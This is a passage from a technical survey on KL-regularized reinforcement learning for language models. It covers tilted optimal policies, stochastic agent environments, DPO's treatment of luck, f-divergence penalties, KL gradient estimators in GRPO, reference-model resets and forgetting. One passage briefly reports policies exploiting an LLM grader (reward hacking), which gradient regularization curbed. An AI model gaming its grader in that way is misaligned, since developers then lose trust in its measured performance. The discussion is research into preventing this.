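Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem. The probability of a transcript is the product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. Only the model's probabilities depend on its parameters, so the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient, and averaging over sampled transcripts weights the random replies correctly. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) removes the environment from the gradient by treating each transition as "deterministic string concatenation", but the gradient doesn't require this assumption, since random replies only make the gradient estimate noisier.

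The chain rule for KL also still holds. The environment's reply probabilities are the same under the trained policy and the reference model, so they cancel in the log-ratio, and the penalty counts only the model's own tokens. This agrees with the common practice, described in *Turn-PPO* (2025), of leaving the environment's tokens out of the loss. *Turn-PPO* also notes that a token-by-token critic is harder to train in this setting, because the state usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole block of outside text.

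Recent work on agents often starts from a general MDP. *RTPO* (2026) treats each complete response as one action and includes tool feedback in the transition probabilities. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) also allows for hidden information, such as a website's database contents. It maximizes expected discounted reward and adds rewards for reaching intermediate milestones. On a web navigation benchmark, this raised the success rate of a 12-billion-parameter model from 6.4% to 43.0%. Neither formulation needs the linear equation, so both avoid its optimism.

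### What the log-ratio measures for an agent

In single-turn text, the sum of β times the log-ratios along a response equals its reward minus the value of the prompt. With random replies, the sum has an extra term:

total reward = V*(x) + Σ_t β · log(π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)) + Σ_t luck_t.

Here luck_t is the value of the state after a reply minus its expected value before the reply. When the gamble in the example wins, the reward of 1 is the sum of a starting value of 0.44, a log-ratio term of −0.24 and luck of 0.80. When it loses, luck is −0.20 and the other terms are the same.

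In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), Oh, Li and colleagues prove that although the log-ratio no longer reveals the reward, β times the log-ratio still equals the optimal advantage, Q* − V*. The advantage can be more useful than the reward for judging an agent, because a bad gamble gets −0.24 whether or not it succeeds. They computed log-ratios from publicly available pairs of models, one before and one after reinforcement learning, and used the resulting scores to pick the best of eight attempts at a task, predict failures and locate mistakes. The scores did better than measures of the model's confidence and trained reward models across five benchmarks and four model families.

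The proof requires the trained model to be the exact optimum for the penalized objective. Oh and colleagues argue that the result extends to algorithms that limit the policy's movement by clipping, because clipping keeps the KL divergence small. But a policy can be close to the reference model without being optimal for any particular reward and β, so the experiments support the result for those algorithms better than the theorem does. Oh and colleagues also describe the advantage as a comparison with the average action. Under a KL penalty, the advantage averages β times the KL divergence (0.05 in the example) over the optimal policy's actions, whereas a comparison with the average action would average zero.

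### When preferences reward luck

DPO compares two transcripts, which cancels the value of the prompt but not the terms that come from the environment's randomness. Suppose a sure action earns 1, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses them equally often, and β = 1. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 2 against 1, so the optimal policy takes it 73% of the time.

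Suppose Bradley–Terry labelers compare transcripts after seeing how the gamble turned out. They nearly always prefer the gamble to the sure action when it succeeds, but usually prefer the sure action when it fails, so they choose the gamble only 42% of the time overall. With enough data, DPO also gambles 42% of the time. It treats luck as label noise, so it learns how often labelers prefer an action instead of the action's average reward. RLHF could learn the three rewards separately, average them over outcomes, and gamble the correct 73% of the time.

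*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) limits its version of DPO to deterministic observations, which suits a model that uses tools to solve math problems. When observations are random, an extra term remains in the derivation. A developer could estimate this term by sampling and add it to the loss as a margin, but the paper leaves this to future work. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) handles random transitions through Q-values, but implements the method only for single turns.

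*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) is less explicit. It writes the next state as a function of the current state and action, even though the environment returns "dynamic feedback". Under this notation, the same message sent in the same state always gets the same reply. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) studies how aligned models affect the outcomes of groups of agents. Its result linking IPO to an optimal policy explicitly requires deterministic transitions, a condition that is hard to meet when another agent writes the reply.

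*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related confusion in robot control. A trajectory can end badly because of bad luck in the environment or because the policy that produced it was poor. A learner that assumes every trajectory came from the optimal policy will mistake poor decisions for bad luck.

Their method records which policy produced each trajectory and scores actions by regret, which is the optimal value of the state minus the value of taking the action and then following the recorded policy. They prove that regret can be computed from the recorded policy and the optimal policy alone, without the reward. It equals a log-probability term plus the expected future KL divergence between the two policies. The proof allows random transitions.

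In tests on six simulated robot tasks, the method had an average success rate of 66% with one comparison per trajectory segment. The data came from a mixture of policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. A similar method without policy labels reached 40%, and one that learned a separate reward model reached 58%, although the reward-model method did better on three of the six tasks. The preferences came from a program that compared estimated regret, the same quantity the method assumes people use, so the advantage might not hold with human labelers.

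### Replacing the KL penalty

A developer can also keep the deterministic setting and change the penalty. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t · log t gives the usual KL divergence, and f(t) = −log t gives KL(π_ref ‖ π). Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives half of the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes squared differences.

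Maximizing the expected reward minus β · D_f, with probabilities that sum to one, gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · g((r(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where g is the inverse of the derivative f′. The number λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If the formula would give a response a negative probability, the optimum gives it zero.

For KL, g is an exponential, so λ(x) can move outside it and become the factor 1/Z(x), but for other divergences λ(x) generally has to stay inside. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) nevertheless writes the general solution with a factor outside. In the yes/no example from the beginning, where the reward is −1 for "no" and 0 for "yes", the chi-squared optimum at β = 1 gives "yes" a probability of 75%. The formula with an outside factor gives 100%. Adding 1 to both rewards changes this to 67%, even though *f-Divergence Regularized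 RLHF* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

The choice of divergence matters most when the penalty is weak:

| Penalty | Chance of "no" at β = 1 | Chance of "no" at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 27% | 0.005% |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 29% | 4.8% |
| Half of chi-squared | 25% | 0% |

The three penalties are nearly equal for small changes, so their results at β = 1 are similar. For larger changes, the reversed KL keeps bad responses fairly common, while chi-squared can eliminate them.

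DPO's cancellation still works when the penalty is an f-divergence. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x), and λ(x) cancels in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) uses this to generalize DPO, replacing the log-ratio in the loss with f′ of the ratio. The derivation requires every response to keep a positive probability, which both directions of KL guarantee but chi-squared doesn't. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) uses the same cancellation for image models. *f-PO* (2024) instead keeps the KL-based target and uses an f-divergence only to measure how far the policy is from it, so the ideal optimum stays the same.

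When the penalty is not KL, the chain rule fails, so the penalties on individual tokens no longer add up to the penalty on the complete response. Suppose a policy chooses each of 100 tokens independently, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 where the reference model has 0.5 and 0.5. The KL divergence is 13.1 nats whether we sum it over tokens or compute it on complete responses. Half of the chi-squared divergence is 12.5 when summed over tokens, but about 2.5 billion when computed on complete responses. Penalizing each token is therefore a different problem from penalizing the complete response, and it has a different optimum.

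Whether a linear equation remains depends on which of these problems the developer chooses. If the penalty applies to complete responses, let w(y) = π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let h(s) be the average of w over the reference model's completions of the prefix s. Then

h(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · h(s + a), and π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · h(s + a)/h(s).

This is the same linear equation and token rule as before, with h in place of z. The developer first has to find λ(x), a single number per prompt that can be estimated from the reference model's samples. But h is no longer the exponential of a value, and it depends on λ(x), so adding the solutions for two rewards doesn't generally solve a new problem with the same penalty.

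If the penalty applies to each token, every prefix has its own λ(s), and the equation is generally nonlinear. For example, with the chi-squared penalty, the value of a prefix is the mean value of the next prefixes under the reference model plus their variance divided by 2β, as long as no token's probability reaches zero. DPO's intermediate terms also no longer cancel along a response, because the difference between λ(s) and the value of the prefix varies from prefix to prefix.

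## Do real training runs reach the optimum the theory describes?

Real training runs don't exactly reach the optimum, and many recent recipes for reasoning models no longer aim at it. Some developers set the KL penalty to zero, others move the reference model during training, and common code for the penalty follows the gradient of a different one. Even with the right objective, a finite network trained for a limited time gets only part of the way to the tilted distribution.

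### The distance that remains

As derived earlier, any policy's objective value falls short of the maximum by β · KL(π ‖ π*). Maximizing the objective therefore minimizes this divergence, which equals the shortfall divided by β. If a policy's objective is 0.01 below the maximum, the divergence is 0.1 nats at β = 0.1 but 10 nats at β = 0.001. So when the penalty is weak, a policy can nearly maximize the objective and still behave very differently from the tilted distribution π*.

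In the earlier example of a common solution at 9% and a rare one at 1%, the optimal policy under a weak penalty uses the rare one in a tenth of its answers. At β = 0.001, a policy that never uses it scores only about 0.0001 lower on the objective, a difference that training noise can easily hide.

When a network can't represent the tilted distribution π*, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves for any restricted family of policies. When the KL penalty is weak, π* gives wrong answers almost no probability, so a policy that still makes mistakes has a large divergence, while one that omits some correct answers has a much smaller one.

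The paper compares fixed policies on a problem with five possible responses, three of them correct. A varied policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in the reference model's proportions. A concentrated policy succeeds 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single response. The varied policy has the higher objective value at β = 0.1 (0.886 versus 0.858), but the concentrated policy has the higher value at β = 0.05 (0.919 versus 0.908). The exact optimum would keep the reference model's proportions in both cases. The paper argues that this pressure to concentrate makes limited networks collapse onto ever fewer correct answers as β falls.

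### How much do errors in the logits matter?

Blondel and colleagues bound the distance in terms of the network's logits. If every logit is within ε of its ideal value and responses have at most T tokens, then KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20 nats, which is too weak to be useful.

The real effect of small errors is much smaller. Hoeffding's lemma limits the divergence at each token to ε²/2, which gives at most 0.05 nats for the whole response. Making ε small is hard because the ideal logits contain V*/β. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the estimated value of a prefix shifts a logit by 10.

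A large enough Transformer can approximate the ideal logits as closely as we like, according to a theorem that Blondel and colleagues cite, but its width has to grow with the vocabulary.

Their experiments used vocabularies of four or eight tokens, sequences of up to eight tokens, and networks with at most 76,609 parameters. The KL divergence always stayed below the bound. When the target put nearly all its probability on one sequence, the divergence went to zero even though the logits stayed far from their ideal values, so accurate logits are sufficient but not necessary for a small divergence. The networks learned by supervised training, with a loss summed over every possible sequence. We can therefore infer little from these results about reinforcement learning, which has to discover good responses by sampling.

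### Estimating the penalty from one response

Computing the KL divergence exactly requires a sum over all responses, so training code estimates it from the responses it has already sampled. For a sampled response y, let ℓ = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and let ρ = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). Programmers use three estimators:

k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2, k3 = ρ − 1 + ℓ.

The table applies them to the earlier policy that answers "yes" 73% of the time, where the reference model answers "yes" half the time.

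| Estimator | If the sample is "yes" | If the sample is "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.378 | −0.616 | 0.110 |
| k2 | 0.072 | 0.190 | 0.104 |
| k3 | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.110 |

The true divergence is 0.110 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly off. Many programmers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

But an accurate estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out. Changing the policy changes the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often each response occurs:

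∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k · ∇log π].

If the programmer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. If the programmer subtracts k from the reward, the policy-gradient method computes only the second term.

For k1, the first term is E_π[∇log π], which is zero, as it was for the baselines earlier. The second term, E_π[ℓ · ∇log π], is therefore the full gradient of the KL divergence. Differentiating k2 also gives ℓ · ∇log π, so using k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient in expectation, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence itself.

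Differentiating k3 gives (1 − ρ) · ∇log π. The ∇log π term averages to zero over π, and the factor ρ turns the average of the other term into an average over π_ref. This leaves −E_ref[∇log π], the gradient of the reversed divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π).

| Estimator and placement | Penalty that training actually applies |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |
| k2 in the loss | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |
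| k1 in the loss | None |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

The last penalty can be negative, which turns it into a bonus for moving away from the reference model. A policy that answers "yes" 99% of the time would get a bonus of 0.98β. The bonus has no upper limit, because KL(π_ref ‖ π) goes to infinity as the probability of "no" goes to zero.

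Tang and Munos consider it a bug to put k3 in the loss. Only the ρ − 1 term of k3 acts as a penalty there, and that term is in the formula just to reduce noise. Doubling it would leave the estimate of the divergence correct on average but double the strength of the penalty.

### Where this code settles

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the usual formula for GRPO, which puts k3 in the loss. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For pass/fail rewards with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it amplifies the reward most when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, so β no longer sets a fixed trade-off between reward and divergence.

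The table shows where each version would settle if training were perfect. It assumes a reference model that succeeds 10% of the time, β = 0.5, large groups, fresh samples, and a penalty on complete responses.

| Gradient of the penalty | Success rate, plain reward | Success rate, reward divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 100% |
| k3 in the loss | 59% | 84% |

Only the first entry, 45%, is the optimum of the penalized objective. More training or a larger network would not change the others, so they are not failures to converge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GRPO that omits the division.

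Most code also applies the estimator to each token separately and adds the results to the loss. This ignores how a token affects later penalties. In the example of whether 91 is prime, starting with "Definitely" adds a penalty of 0.328 nats on the second word, but the token-by-token loss does not count this against the first word. Even with k2, training would settle on "Definitely" 68% of the time instead of the optimal 61%. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if each token's update includes the penalties on all later tokens.

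### Does the wrong gradient matter in practice?

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on problems with 100 possible responses. The correct gradient moved the policy toward the tilted distribution, and more samples brought it closer. With k3 in the loss, the policy converged to the optimum for the reversed divergence.

The difference nearly disappeared when an 8-billion-parameter model learned math. At β = 0.001, using the correct gradient and putting k3 in the loss gave similar rewards at each KL divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to agree.

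The choice of gradient mattered more when training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, where the initial divergence was large. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss barely reduced it. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four of the combinations on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. They attribute the collapse to bias and noise. The unlimited bonus described above is a likely reason. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, probably because a term that averages to zero still adds noise.

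Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on math tests and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. These comparisons hold β fixed, but the two policies may not have been equally far from the reference model. Lower values of β also gave higher accuracy, so part of the gain could come from a difference in effective penalty strength. That would be consistent with the similar reward–KL curves Tang and Munos found.

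Developers have started to correct the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that generated the token. Differentiating this product gives both terms of the gradient, which makes it correct for each token but still omits the effect on later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a similar factor that equals 1 but has the gradient ∇log π. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a version with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

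k3 has another weakness when it is computed over complete responses, because ρ is then the exponential of a sum over tokens and can become enormous. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) therefore replaces k3 with k2, and finds k2 the most robust of the three estimators on Sudoku puzzles.

Not everyone has adopted these corrections. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a review of practical problems in post-training, reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still uses k3 in the loss. It also warns that popular software libraries average the loss differently by default, so the same recipe can produce different results.

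### Weak penalties, no penalty and clipping

A correct gradient makes little difference if β is tiny. If a policy scores higher than the reference model on the objective, its KL divergence from the reference is at most its reward gain divided by β. For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, a value that A*-PO and other methods use. A policy needs only 14 nats to always solve a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts.

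Other recipes drop the penalty altogether. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites DAPO, an open-source system, among work by researchers who consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also abandoned it for tasks with rule-based rewards. The published formula doesn't always show what a developer did. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, includes a KL penalty in its objective but lists a coefficient of 0.0.

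Without a KL penalty, every policy that always succeeds at a pass/fail task is equally good, so the outcome depends on the starting point and the training algorithm.

Most of these recipes still clip their updates. Let w be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and let A be the advantage, which is positive for responses better than the group's average. The method maximizes the average of

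min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip limits w to the given range. Once a good token's probability has risen by a fraction ε, this batch gives no further reason to raise it.

Clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, so it doesn't keep the policy near the reference model. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability could rise by 20% in each of 25 batches and end up about 95 times as high. If the developer makes only one update per batch, the probability ratio w is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect.

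*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds another safeguard, which excludes responses with negative advantages from training when the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated them. This improved stability in some runs, but the safeguard also compares the policy with a recent version of itself.

### Resetting the reference model

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer, because the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same problem in ProRL, where training with a fixed reference stalled after a few hundred steps.

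The theory predicts some slowing. At the optimum, another nat of divergence would add as much penalty as reward, so the policy should stop changing. Resetting the reference changes the objective and lets the policy move again.

If each round reaches its exact optimum, the first round produces π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). The second starts from π₁ and produces

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β).

After k rounds the exponent is kr/β, the same as after one round at β/k. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses this relation to assign a nominal penalty to each round. In the earlier pass/fail task, ten exact rounds at β = 1 would give the same 99.96% success rate as one round at β = 0.1. Repeated resets therefore gradually remove the penalty, even if β never changes in the code.

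Real rounds don't match this calculation. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did better than keeping the original reference and dividing β by the round number, although the two would be equivalent if every round converged. They argue that resets help by leading training to flatter regions, where small changes in the policy have little effect on the reward and reward models are more accurate.

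They then replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which favors flat regions directly. This worked better than the KL penalty in their experiments on human feedback and math, and it stopped policies from exploiting a language model that graded their answers. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, so it doesn't strictly apply to text. It also doesn't rule out a flat region where the reward model is wrong.

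### What limits drift when there is no penalty?

Stopping training early can replace the KL penalty. If each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η · r), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, the policy after t updates is the tilted distribution at β = 1/(ηt). Taking fewer or smaller steps therefore has exactly the same effect as a stronger penalty. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acted much like stopping sooner.

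Proven limits for practical algorithms are looser. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) shows that each update increases the KL divergence from the starting model by at most r_max/β at any prefix, where r_max is the largest possible reward. The proof applies to an algorithm with a KL penalty, and the limit becomes infinite when β is zero.

Training a policy on its own responses may also keep it close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers from another source. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model math, science and tool use, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities and had moved less in KL from the starting model.

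To study the cause, they used a small network that had learned to classify both clothing and handwritten digits. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so each image had several correct answers. The network's KL divergence from the original network on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

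Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The benefit therefore comes from the distribution the network learns, and reinforcement learning is only one way to reach a distribution close to the original network's.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from wrong answers was responsible, as another group had proposed. A method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the effect to on-policy data. Generating new samples at every epoch substantially reduced forgetting, but training only on samples from the initial model was not enough.

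The theoretical support is weaker than the experimental support. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail rewards and a convex family of policies, policy gradients converge to the successful policy closest to the starting one. But their proof treats training as repeatedly keeping the correct samples and then fitting the policy to them, with both steps done exactly, and ordinary gradient ascent can behave differently.

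In the earlier example, the common solution starts at 9%, the rare one at 1%, and a wrong answer at 90%, each with its own logit. Gradient ascent raises the logit of a correct response in proportion to its current probability, so the common solution gains faster. By the time the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the common solution is about 70 times as likely as the rare one, up from 9 times. This happens even with exact gradients. Yet the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.81 nats, hardly more than the minimum of 1.76 for that success rate. A policy can therefore lose most of its variety while its KL stays close to the minimum for its success rate.

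This may help explain why *RL's Razor* can be right about forgetting even though other studies report lost diversity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning raised the success rate of single attempts but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts, sometimes below the original model's.

The tendency of on-policy training to keep a policy close may also depend on recent samples. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test methods that learn from samples generated by older versions of the policy. When Shah and colleagues trained on such samples, training was unstable without a penalty, but adding a k1 penalty to the reward or a k3 penalty to the loss stabilized it.

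### Which results still apply to the trained model?

Some of the theory holds for every policy, however the developer trained it. No policy can exceed the reward–KL frontier, and the square-root limit applies whenever the reference model's rewards meet the limit's conditions. The path-integral formula still gives the optimal value, although the trained model may not achieve it. Trained policies must be close to tilted distributions, however, for the results on reading a reward from the log-ratio, combining separately tuned models or changing β after training.

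| Practice | What we can infer about the trained model |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, correct gradient, moderate β | The tilted formulas hold approximately if training nearly converges |
| Fixed reference, k3 in the loss | The formulas hold approximately for small changes; for larger ones, the reversed-KL optimum is the better guide |
| Very small β | A nearly maximal objective value does not show that the policy is near the tilted distribution |
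| Repeated resets | The tilted formulas hold at β/k only if all k rounds converge on the same reward |
| No penalty, with clipping or early stopping | The tilted formulas hold only if the updates happen to follow the tilted path |

A developer can test whether a trained policy is a tilted distribution by plotting log(π/π_ref) against the reward for several responses to one prompt. If it is, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. Responses with equal reward must then have the same log-ratio, whatever β is. So if two correct answers earn the same reward, but training has made one ten times as likely and the other less likely, the policy is not a tilted distribution for that reward at any β.
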